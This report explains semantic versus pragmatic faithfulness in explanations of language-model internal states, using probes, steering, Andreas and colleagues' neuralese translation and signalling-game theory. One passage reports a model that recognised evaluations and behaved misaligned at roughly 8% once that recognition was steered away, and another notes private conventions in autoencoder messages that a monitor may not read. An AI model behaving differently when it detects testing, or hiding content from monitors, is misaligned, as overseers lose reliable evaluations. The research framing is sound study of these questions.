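# Semantic and Pragmatic Faithfulness in Explanations of Model Internals

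## Internal states, explanations and two meanings of "faithful"

As a language model turns a prompt into an answer, it computes many intermediate vectors, called its internal states. Interpretability researchers try to explain these states in terms people can read, often in a sentence about what a state represents. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate to the model, which can mean two things. It can preserve the information the state carries about the situation (semantic faithfulness) or what the rest of the network does because of the state (pragmatic faithfulness). *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) drew this distinction for the messages that artificial agents send each other.

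An explanation can be faithful in one sense but not the other. Suppose a user mentions a long ward round and then asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Partway through the network, a state records that the user is a doctor, and a researcher who inspects the state can recover this fact almost every time. But no later part of the network uses it, and the chatbot gives the same cautious answer it would give a user who isn't a doctor. Someone then explains the state as "The model believes the user is a doctor". This sentence correctly reports what the state carries. ("Believes" means only that the state supports a high probability that the user is a doctor. It implies nothing about consciousness.) But a safety team worried about people who pose as doctors to get unguarded medical advice will wrongly expect the answer to change when the user drops the pose.

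### States, probes and interventions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability for non-experts. The network assigns each token a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it as $h_\ell^t$, for layer $\ell$ and position $t$, so the state in the doctor example might be $h_{20}^{14}$, the vector that layer 20 produces at the fourteenth token. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

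Attention, one of the two parts of each layer, also moves information between positions. In a model that writes from left to right, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The downstream components of $h_{20}^{14}$ are therefore the layers from 21 upwards, at token 14 and every later token, including those in the answer. A state can contain a fact that never reaches the output because none of these components uses it. They may also use the fact for one prompt but not for the next.

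To find out what a state carries, researchers usually train a probe. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes probes as auxiliary predictors, often linear, that decode a labelled property from an internal vector. For the doctor example, a researcher would collect activations from many conversations with doctors and many with other people, train a small classifier to separate them, and test it on conversations it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but much less about where it came from. In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98, and took this as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports the same range of accuracies on the same task without a language model,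 using only weighted counts of short word and character sequences in the user's messages. The published figures therefore can't establish whether the model has a picture of the user.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and record what happens to the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses as its benchmark an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and an internal feature associated with Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in finding the capital, the swap should have had no effect.

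Steering is a common form of intervention. The researcher adds a direction $v$ to the activation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) contains a way to score the result when the state represents some quantity $f$ and a known function $g$ gives the correct output for each value of $f$. The researcher shifts the represented value by $\delta f$ and compares the network's new output $\tilde{y}$ with what the shifted value ought to produce:

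$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{y} - g(f + \delta f) \rVert^2\right]$$

A probe can read $f$ accurately and still find a direction that does badly on this score.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied a case close to the doctor example in real models. They averaged the activations for sentences in which a user claims expertise, subtracted the average for sentences in which a user admits to being a beginner, and used the resulting direction to measure how expert the model takes the user to be. They then asked three small open models career questions from 20 occupations, adding a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The expertise score varied with the user's race and gender, but the reading level of the answers, their measure of behaviour, mostly did not. However, the caption to the plot that pools all occupations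 reports no significant race or gender differences in the expertise score, while plots for particular occupations show significant gaps between demographic groups.

Steering along the expertise direction raised the reading level of answers. In a separate hiring task, it raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the opposite way lowered the rate to 24.8%. So a flat behavioural result may not justify concluding that nothing later uses the direction. The differences that arise without steering may be too small to show in behaviour, or may show only in an output that nobody measured.

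In other cases, a belief about the user clearly drives the answer. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed the activations of three open models into a "user vector" of 128 numbers and wrote edited versions back into the network. Lowering the user's inferred income shifted travel recommendations towards cheaper options, and changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. Here, a sentence describing what the model believes about its user would be a decent guide to its behaviour. The paper's 78% success rate for edits in Llama-3.1-8B (against 21% for steering on the raw activations) counts only changed answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. It shows that an edit rewrote the belief, but not that other behaviour followed. Answers about attributes the edit did not target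 also flipped 37% of the time.

### What "faithful" usually means

The standard definition of faithfulness, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worried that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

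Usefulness to the reader does not make an explanation faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe the opposite extreme, a printout of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but which no reader would find plausible.

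Much therefore depends on what "true reasoning process" means, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is. One assumption they found behind existing tests is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions, which makes predictions the only standard. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through quite different steps.

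Later definitions differ on whether faithfulness depends on a model's internal states themselves or on their effects. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own at each layer, whatever the final answer. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation that assigns importance scores is faithful if the scores predict the observed effects of interventions within a set tolerance, provided that training has prepared the model for those interventions. Šekrst and Geld also focus on effects, requiring that the role an explanation attributes to a state be the role the state plays in producing the output. The doctor sentence could do well by a standard of content and badly by a standard of effects, and the 2020 definition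 gives no basis for choosing between those verdicts.

Even researchers who agree to look only at effects have not settled on a measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. Two common measures for these are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for its answer on input $x$, and $R$ is the set of words that the explanation picks out, then

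$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R).$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness scores. For example, a hypothetical film-review classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.95 if the review contains "excellent" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. One review contains both words, but the explanation picks out only "excellent". Keeping only that word leaves the score at 0.95, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Deleting it also leaves the score at 0.95, because "superb" is still there, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value for this classifier.

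Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures, and a third that checks whether importance scores predict changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation's claim about the model to be correct, but a list of highlighted words could mean either that the words were enough for the answer or that the answer depended on them. They would choose between these meanings according to how the explanation will be used. All eight measures they analyse use only the model's output scores, so none of them tests what an internal state carries.

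Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found a similar lack of agreement for chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. Training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its scores on the others.

### One semantic test and two pragmatic ones

The state $h$ supports a probability distribution $p(s \mid h)$ over situations $s$, such as who the user is. A reader who takes the explanation $e$ at its word arrives at another distribution, $p(s \mid e)$. The explanation is semantically faithful to the extent that the two distributions agree. In the doctor example, $p(s \mid h)$ might assign 97% to "doctor" and $p(s \mid e)$ nearly 100%, so the two nearly agree. In practice, researchers have to estimate $p(s \mid h)$ with a probe or a similar tool, and the estimate is subject to that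 tool's weaknesses.

For the pragmatic notion, let $F(h)$ be the output distribution that the downstream components produce from $h$. An explanation can be tested against $F(h)$ in two ways, which have different requirements.

- **Substitution.** Someone builds a state $\hat{h}(e)$ from the explanation alone, puts it in the place of $h$, and checks whether $F(\hat{h}(e))$ matches $F(h)$. Natural language autoencoders, pairs of models trained to turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation, make this possible for explanations in plain English.
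- **Prediction.** A reader sees the explanation and forecasts the output, ideally also the output after a change to the prompt or the state. The test compares the forecast with what the model does.

Suppose a long description of the state in the doctor example is good enough to rebuild the state from, and includes the clause "the user is a doctor". If we change "doctor" to "plumber" and rebuild the state, the output stays the same because nothing downstream uses the occupation, so the true description and the false one both pass the substitution test. In the prediction test, a reader who learns that the model believes the user is a doctor will tend to predict a more technical answer and be wrong, whereas the false sentence "The model has no idea what the user does for a living" leads to the right prediction. To pass both the semantic test and the prediction test, the explanation must include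 both that the state records that the user is a doctor and that the answer does not depend on it.

An explanation can also do well at substitution and badly at prediction, or the reverse. A string of gibberish could in principle be enough to rebuild a state exactly, even though no human reader could predict anything from it. "The model is about to answer Austin" makes prediction trivial but would rebuild very little of the state. Lyu and colleagues discuss this second problem as label leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer but not how the model reached it.

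One could object that an unused state does not represent anything. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which activations represent a property only if they correlate with it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. By that standard, "The model believes the user is a doctor" is false in the example. One reason to prefer this stricter usage is that people hear "believes" as implying some influence on conduct. The weaker usage has a practical advantage, because experiments can test separately what information a state carries and what the network does with it. A vocabulary that merges the two makes it hard to report that a state carries information the network does not use.

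*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a related distinction between ontological faithfulness (accuracy about the real structure) and instrumental adequacy (fitness for a purpose such as prediction or control). This does not match the distinction between semantic and pragmatic faithfulness. For example, the paper classes a probe that predicts a label as merely instrumental, whereas this report treats it as evidence about semantic content.

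### Other uses of "pragmatic"

Linguists and philosophers of language use "pragmatic" for what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), someone declines a lunch invitation by saying only that they have a one o'clock class they haven't prepared for. The philosopher Paul Grice called this an implicature, and explained it by the listener's assumption that the speaker is being cooperative and relevant. Pragmatic faithfulness concerns only what downstream components do, so it requires no such reasoning about intentions. But implicature still affects how people interpret an explanation. Someone who reads "The model believes the user is a doctor" will normally assume that the remark is relevant to the answer, so even a true description of the state can mislead them if the state didn't affect the answer.

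"Pragmatic interpretability" is a separate idea, a policy for choosing research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems whose solutions would directly benefit safety, with progress measured on concrete proxy tasks. Its motivating example is a test Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete but sufficient for this purpose.

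## Translating a message by the belief it conveys or the action it produces

The distinction between semantic and pragmatic faithfulness comes from work on vectors simpler than a language model's activations. By 2017, several groups had trained pairs of neural networks to cooperate on a task by sending each other vectors. Training rewarded only success at the task, so the networks settled on whatever code worked. Andreas and colleagues called such codes "neuralese" and tried to translate them into English.

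The running example is a driving game in which two cars must cross an intersection without colliding, though neither can see the other. If a trained pair succeeds, the cars must be exchanging something useful. They could be sending their exact coordinates at every step, or only announcing when they enter and leave the intersection. A person could tell which if the messages were in English, but not by looking at the 64 numbers that make up each message in these experiments.

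Machine translation normally learns from parallel texts, but nobody can write them for English and neuralese, the vector messages that networks send each other. One could instead put people and networks in the same situations, record what each sends, and match every vector with the phrase that most often accompanies it. But people and networks may choose to talk about different things. In a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues paired a car that reports its move from square (0,3) to square (1,4) with a driver who says "in the intersection". A listener learns different things from these messages, though they can occur together.

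### Three shapes and two levers

In the formal version, player $a$ (the speaker) observes $x_a$ and sends a message $z$. Player $b$ (the listener) observes $x_b$, receives $z$ and takes an action $u_b$. In the driving game each car plays both parts at every step. There are then two candidates for the meaning of $z$:

$$\text{semantic: } p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \qquad\qquad \text{pragmatic: } p(u_b \mid z, x_b)$$

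A message's semantic meaning is what the listener can infer from it about the speaker's situation, and its pragmatic meaning is what the listener does on receiving it. Both depend on $x_b$, because two listeners can learn different things from the same message. A driver who already knows that the other three roads are closed learns nothing from "I'm coming from the north."

To show that the definitions can disagree, Andreas and colleagues imagine two languages. The blue language has the words "square", "hexagon" and "circle", one for each of three shapes. The red language has only "few", for the square, and "many", for the hexagon and the circle. The speaker names a shape they are given, and the listener must then pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The 2017 paper shows the sizes only in a drawing, but *Learning from Language* (Andreas, 2018) states that the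 circle is small and the other two shapes are large. Two blue speakers can win every time, while two red speakers can win at most two times in three, because "many" covers one large shape and one small one.

Now suppose a blue speaker says "hexagon" to a red listener, and a translator has to pick the red word. If the three shapes are equally likely, the listener ends up with one of these beliefs:

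| Message | Square | Hexagon | Circle | Divergence from "hexagon" | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | large |
| "many" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | no preference |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | large |

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution $\beta'$ is from another, $\beta$:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_x \beta(x) \ln \frac{\beta(x)}{\beta'(x)}$$

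Only the hexagon has any probability under "hexagon", so the sum has one term. For "many" this term is $\ln(1 / \tfrac12)$. For "few" it is $\ln(1/0)$, which is infinite, because "few" rules out the speaker's shape.

A translator who cares about belief therefore chooses "many", but the listener then has to guess which lever to pull. One who cares about action chooses "few", which leads the listener to pull the right lever but also to believe, wrongly, that the hexagon is a square.

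The divergence penalizes false translations much more than vague ones. A listener who hears nothing gives each shape a probability of 1/3, for a divergence of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so by this measure silence is a better translation of "hexagon" than "few" is. The same penalty applies in the other direction, where every blue word is infinitely far from "many" because each rules out at least one shape that "many" leaves open. An explanation more specific than the state it describes would have the same problem.

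Andreas and colleagues accept that matching actions would be the natural standard if the only aim were to get people and machines to work together. But they also wanted users to form true beliefs about what a system computes and which abstractions it uses, and the shapes game shows that optimising for the right action can give users false beliefs. So they chose to match beliefs, and then asked how much this choice could reduce performance.

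### Scoring a translation

To turn the semantic definition into a procedure, they need the listener's belief, which they write as $\beta$. They compute it with one application of Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a', x_b)}$$

The listener asks how often the speaker would send $z$ in each possible situation, and weights the answer by how likely that situation was to begin with. For "many", the hexagon and the circle each contribute $1 \times \tfrac13$ and the square contributes 0, which gives the half-and-half belief in the table. The formula needs no grammar or dictionary, only the frequencies with which a speaker uses each message, so it applies to a vector as well as to a phrase. (Rational speech act models add a further layer, in which the listener also considers why the speaker preferred this message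 to the alternatives.)

A good translation should produce the same belief in every context where it might occur, so the score $q$ averages the divergence over contexts:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big) \;\middle|\; z, z' \right]$$

This average weights each situation $(x_a, x_b)$ in proportion to $p(x_a, x_b)\, p(z \mid x_a)\, p(z' \mid x_a)$, so situations in which both messages are likely count most. The translation of a vector $z_r$ is the English phrase $z_h$ with the lowest $q(z_r, z_h)$, and the same rule with the roles exchanged translates English into vectors.

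The exact sums run over every possible observation, which is usually too many, so the method estimates $q$ by sampling:

1. Draw many situations $(x_a, x_b)$ from the game. For each one, draw a distractor $x_a'$, another state that the speaker could have been in given what the listener sees.
2. Give each situation the weight $p(z \mid x_a)\, p(z' \mid x_a)$, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
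3. Compute the divergence between the two beliefs, using only the true state and the distractor.
4. Add up the divergences, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose an agent sends a certain vector 45% of the time in the true state and 5% of the time in the distractor, and the two states are equally likely beforehand. Given the vector, the true state then has probability 0.9. If people use the phrase "going north" 30% of the time in the true state and 20% in the distractor, the true state has probability 0.6 given the phrase. The divergence between these two beliefs is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. The program calculates this divergence for every phrase on a fixed list and keeps the phrase with the lowest total.

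Andreas and colleagues estimated these frequencies with models. For people, they fitted a small network that predicts a player's words from what the player sees. An agent's message also depends on its memory of earlier steps, so they trained a second network to imitate the agent's messages from the current observation alone. They added random noise to the messages during training, which also helped to smooth the probabilities. Without some smoothing, $q$ can be undefined. In the shapes game, for example, nobody uses "hexagon" and "few" for the same shape, so every weight for that pair is zero.

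Unlike matching by co-occurrence, matching by belief can select a message with the right meaning even when few people use it. If nine drivers in ten talk about whose turn it is and one in ten reports a position, as the agent does, co-occurrence would translate the agent's position reports as "you first", the most common message in those situations. Matching by belief would select the minority's position reports. The paper's second proposition covers the general case. If several groups of people use different strategies with no messages in common, and only one group's messages match the agent's exactly ($q = 0$), then every vector translates into a message from that group, however rare its messages are. The proposition follows directly from the definition of $q$ and requires that somebody in the human data already talks the way the agent does.

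### What matching beliefs guarantees about reward

The first proposition concerns the cost of choosing belief over action. The game has one message and one action, with a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on $x_a$, $x_b$ and the action. The listener is rational in the sense of choosing the action with the highest expected reward under its belief:

$$U(z, x_b) = \arg\max_u \sum_{x_a} p(x_a \mid z, x_b)\, r(x_a, x_b, u)$$

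If the translation $z'$ has an average divergence of at most $D$ from the original $z$, the listener's expected reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

The proof compares two listeners in the same context. One receives $z$, holds the belief $\beta$ and takes its best action $u$. The other receives the translation $z'$, holds the belief $\beta'$ and takes its best action $u'$. Write $V_\beta(u)$ for the expected reward of $u$ under the belief $\beta$, and $\delta$ for the total variation distance between the beliefs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When a quantity lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $\delta$. So

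$$V_\beta(u) \;\le\; V_{\beta'}(u) + \delta \;\le\; V_{\beta'}(u') + \delta \;\le\; V_\beta(u') + 2\delta .$$

The first and last steps exchange one belief for the other, and each adds $\delta$ to the bound on the loss. The middle step follows from rationality, because $u'$ is by definition the best action under $\beta'$. The loss from acting on the translation is therefore at most $2\delta$ in any one context.

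It remains to express $\delta$ in terms of the divergence. Pinsker's inequality gives $D_{KL} \ge 2\delta^2$ in each context. Jensen's inequality says that the square of an average is no larger than the average of the squares, so

$$D \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}] \;\ge\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] \;\ge\; 2\,(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 .$$

Hence $\mathbb{E}[\delta] \le \sqrt{D/2}$, and the expected loss is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

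This guarantee is useful only for very close translations. A divergence of 0.005 limits the loss to 0.1 out of a total reward of 1, and halving that limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. At $D = 0.5$ the limit reaches 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the loss from translating "hexagon" as "many", where $D \approx 0.69$. A tighter proof wouldn't help in this case, because a red listener who hears "many" and happens to settle on "small" loses the whole reward when the shape is a hexagon.

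The published proof also leaves a gap between this result and the score $q$. The derivation works if $D$ averages over the contexts in which the listener receives the message. But $q$ gives most weight to situations in which both $z$ and $z'$ are likely, and the proof switches from one average to the other without justification. The difference can matter. Suppose day and night are equally common, both players know which it is, and the speaker has to tell the listener to turn left or right. The agent's vector always means "left". The English phrase means "left" by day and "right" by night, and each speaker errs one time in a thousand. At night the two messages support opposite beliefs, with a divergence of about 6.9. But they almost never occur in the same situation then, so nights receive a weight of only about 0.002, and $q$ is about 0.014. For this $q$, the bound gives a loss of at most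 0.17, but the listener goes the wrong way nearly every night and loses about half the reward.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the difference in expected reward, so the translation can still change the listener's action. Suppose the original message puts the probability of a small shape at 0.51, and the translation puts it at 0.49. The first listener pulls "small" and the second pulls "large". Their expected rewards differ by only 0.02, so the translation is excellent by the proposition's standard, but it is useless for predicting which lever the listener will pull. The paper's claim that belief-matching approximately keeps "the nice properties of the pragmatic approach" therefore holds for the listener's reward but can fail for the listener's action, which the paper uses to define pragmatic meaning.

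### Why the guarantee runs only one way

Preserving the listener's action places no similar bound on the difference in beliefs. Translating the message as "few" does not worsen the listener's decision at the lever, but the divergence in belief is infinite. The listener's choice depends only on whether a small shape is more likely than a large one, so a translator can preserve the action by preserving that one fact about the belief.

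A richer task would require the translation to preserve more. For example, "few" would fail if the listener had to name the shape. For any two different beliefs, there is a pair of bets between which their holders would choose differently, so a translation that kept the listener's reward at its best in every conceivable game would also have to preserve the belief. Testing a translation on a handful of tasks can't establish that it preserves the belief, and the same is true of testing an explanation of a model with a few behavioural checks.

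The bound is harder to apply inside a language model, where the later layers take the place of the listener. Andreas and colleagues consider their rationality assumption weak because it only requires the listener to do as well as it can given a fixed speaker, and they expect most flexible networks to meet it after training by gradient descent. That is plausible for an agent trained on rewards for its own actions, but the later layers of a language model have no separate reward. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce average error over a body of text, which does not ensure that layers 21 and above take the best action given every fact a probe could read from layer 20.

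Without that assumption, the middle step of the proof fails, and even a perfect match in belief does not guarantee the same output. Two activations might both support a 97% probability that the user is a doctor, but differ in another direction that affects whether the model refuses to answer. If a researcher replaces one with the other, the belief about the user's job stays the same ($D = 0$) but the output changes. This can happen because a layer of a network responds to the whole vector, while the rational listener in the proposition responds to a message only through the belief it supports.

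### The colour, bird and driving games

The experiments in *Translating Neuralese* use small agents from 2017, each with a memory of 256 numbers. In two reference games, the players see a pair of candidates, and the speaker has to tell the listener which one is the target. One game uses colours, and the available English messages are single words from a public survey of colour names. The other uses photographs of birds, and the messages are the 50 most common two-word phrases from a set of human descriptions.

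For the driving game, the researchers recruited pairs of online workers, told them they were driving in thick fog near a car they couldn't see, and let them send messages of one to three words. The pairs played 382 games on five road layouts, each on an 8-by-8 grid, and sent more than 2,000 messages. The researchers kept 100 games for testing.

In the belief test, a listener receives a translated message and two possible states, and must identify which state the speaker was in. Random guessing scores 0.50. For translations into English, the listener is a simple model of a human that scores how well a set of words fits a state. It matched real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and for driving. Andreas and colleagues compare their method with choosing a message at random and with a "direct" method, which picks the message most likely to accompany the original.

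| Belief test | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No translation** | | | |
| Agent to agent | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Human to simulated human | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Agent's vector into English** | | | |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| **English into agent's vector** | | | |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
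| Direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching does best in every comparison. For colours, the simulated human did slightly better with translated vectors (0.86) than with people's own words (0.83). Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agent had found a better way to describe colours than the people in the data, and that translation preserved it. The translations are readable. One colour message came out as "olive, puke, pea, grey, brown", and one about a bird as "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown". The researchers infer that the bird agent relies on coarse features such as size and colour.

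The driving results are much weaker. Translation into English, the direction that matters for explaining an agent, scores 0.57, which isn't far above guessing. Two agents score only 0.85 with each other, so their messages don't fully identify the state, but translation loses most of what they do convey. The direct method scores below chance in both directions, which fits the worry that drivers and agents talk about different things.

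Only the driving game has a separate test of behaviour. In the reference games, the listener's action is to pick the speaker's target, so the belief test and the game are the same. In the driving test, an agent shared the road with a recording of a human player, which repeated the person's moves and messages exactly and did not respond to anything the agent sent.

| Driving test | Average reward | Completion rate |
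|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Agent and recorded human, random translation | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Agent and recorded human, direct translation | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Agent and recorded human, belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |

Belief matching recovers about a third of the gap between random translation and a shared language, and direct translation recovers about a quarter. The table gives no margins of error. With 100 test games, the difference between completion rates of 0.64 and 0.67 is about three games, and belief matching and direct translation tie on this measure. Direct translation does nearly as well as belief matching overall, which is odd because it scored below chance on the belief test, but possibly an agent can avoid many collisions without knowing exactly where the other car is. That would be the lever problem on a larger scale.

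Because the recorded human ignores incoming messages, this test covers only the translation of English into vectors. In the driving game, nobody measured whether a person who reads a translated vector would drive better or could predict what the other car would do next. The theorem doesn't directly answer these questions either, because it covers a single message and a single action, and Andreas and colleagues present it as a source of intuition about idealised games.

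### Encoders and decoders as speakers and listeners

At the end of the paper, Andreas and colleagues propose extending the method to neural networks that have an encoder, which turns an input into a vector, and a decoder, which computes an output from that vector. They would treat the encoder as a speaker and the decoder as a listener, and translate the "beliefs" that the vector supports to explain which features of the input it transmits. Andreas later connected this to a standard way of explaining a single unit in an image classifier, which is to collect the images that activate it most strongly. The translation method would add a phrase that summarizes those images.

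A language model can be split in the same way at any layer. If it is split after layer 20, the layers up to 20 are the speaker, the activation is the message, and the later layers are the listener. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. These add a second speaker and listener, whose message is English text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explicitly treats this second pair as a case of emergent communication, and distinguishes what the pair encodes, including any private conventions, from what an outside monitor can read.

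Work on the original problem has continued on a small scale. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) uses machine translation without parallel texts to turn the messages of agents playing reference games into English, and checks the translations against image captions. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes how to interpret such messages as a little-studied question.

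A small project called *Neural Babel* scored translations by both content and effect. Its speaker network saw five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sent 12 numbers to a listener network that had to identify the selected objects. The pair was right 99.6% of the time. A third network, trained to translate these messages into rules, gave exactly the right rule in 38% of cases. When the project also accepted any rule that picked out the same objects, the figure rose to 43%. The extra rules have the right effect on those five objects, but some would select the wrong objects in another set.

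The belief score is difficult to compute for a language model. It requires knowing which situations the speaker could be in, how likely each one is, and how often people would use each phrase in each of them. For a driving game on an 8-by-8 grid, researchers can estimate all this with a few hundred recorded games. For a chatbot, the possible situations include everything that could be true of a user and a conversation, and nobody has a record of what people would say in each one. In practice, researchers choose a few properties in advance, such as the user's occupation, and estimate the belief about those. A translation can match perfectly on these properties and still omit or misstate something else in the activation.

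## What a state encodes and what later computation uses

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) gave philosophers a simple model of how signals get their content. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts that Lewis started from cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, one light if by land and two if by sea. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the situation and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. How well both players do depends on the act and the situation together. Lewis assumed that both players choose rationally. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, which is closer to how training adjusts a network.

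### The information a signal carries and the function it serves

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, argue that a signal in such a game has two kinds of content. Its informational content is the probability of each situation given the signal. This depends only on how common the situations are and how the sender behaves, so it would be the same if the receiver ignored every signal. It corresponds to what Andreas and colleagues call semantic meaning, before the listener adds its own observations.

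Functional content concerns why the players keep using the signal as they do. To calculate it, Shea and colleagues take each situation in which the sender uses the signal and find how much more the players earn than they would without signals (the baseline). They weight that gain by the probability of the situation given the signal, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A signal has functional content only if the players have settled into stable habits and the receiver responds to this signal differently from at least one other.

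The two can differ even when the players' interests coincide. In one of their cases, three situations are equally likely but the sender has only two signals. Both players earn the same amount:

| Situation | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The best they can do is use one signal, M1, for both S1 and S2, and the other for S3. The receiver answers M1 with act 1 and the other signal with act 3. The informational content of M1 is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0). Without signals, the receiver's best policy is to always choose act 3, which earns (2 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4 on average. In S1, act 1 earns 3 more than this baseline. In S2 it earns only the baseline 4, so the players have no reason to keep using M1 because of its payoff in S2. The functional content of M1 is therefore (1, 0, 0). M1 functions as a signal for S1, although the sender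 uses it just as often in S2.

If act 1 earned 5 instead of 4 in S2, the baseline would still be 4, and the gains would be 3 and 1. The functional content would become (0.75, 0.25, 0), but the informational content would stay the same, so a researcher who examined only the correlation between signals and situations would see no change.

Functional content can also be false. Shea and colleagues describe a courtship game in which high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. A male who sends the signal is equally likely to be high-quality or low-quality, and the signal is correct if read as a statement of that probability. But only matings with high-quality males leave both partners better off than the baseline. The signal's functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false whenever a low-quality male sends it.

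The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already based content on the receiver, or "consumer". According to *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, on her account a signal represents the conditions under which the receiver's response brings the benefits that explain why the signalling system evolved. The paper applies this to vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear a particular alarm call. The call means "leopard" because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. If six in ten of these calls were false alarms, the informational content would be a 40% chance of a leopard, the functional content would be "leopard", and the pragmatic meaning, in Andreas and colleagues' sense, would be "run up a tree".

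A probe on a language model estimates informational content. Functional content is much harder to establish, because it depends on which situations made the later layers' response to the state useful during training. An intervention tests only whether the later layers respond to the state. In the doctor example they don't, so the state has informational content about the user's job but no functional content.

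### Can a state have content that nothing uses?

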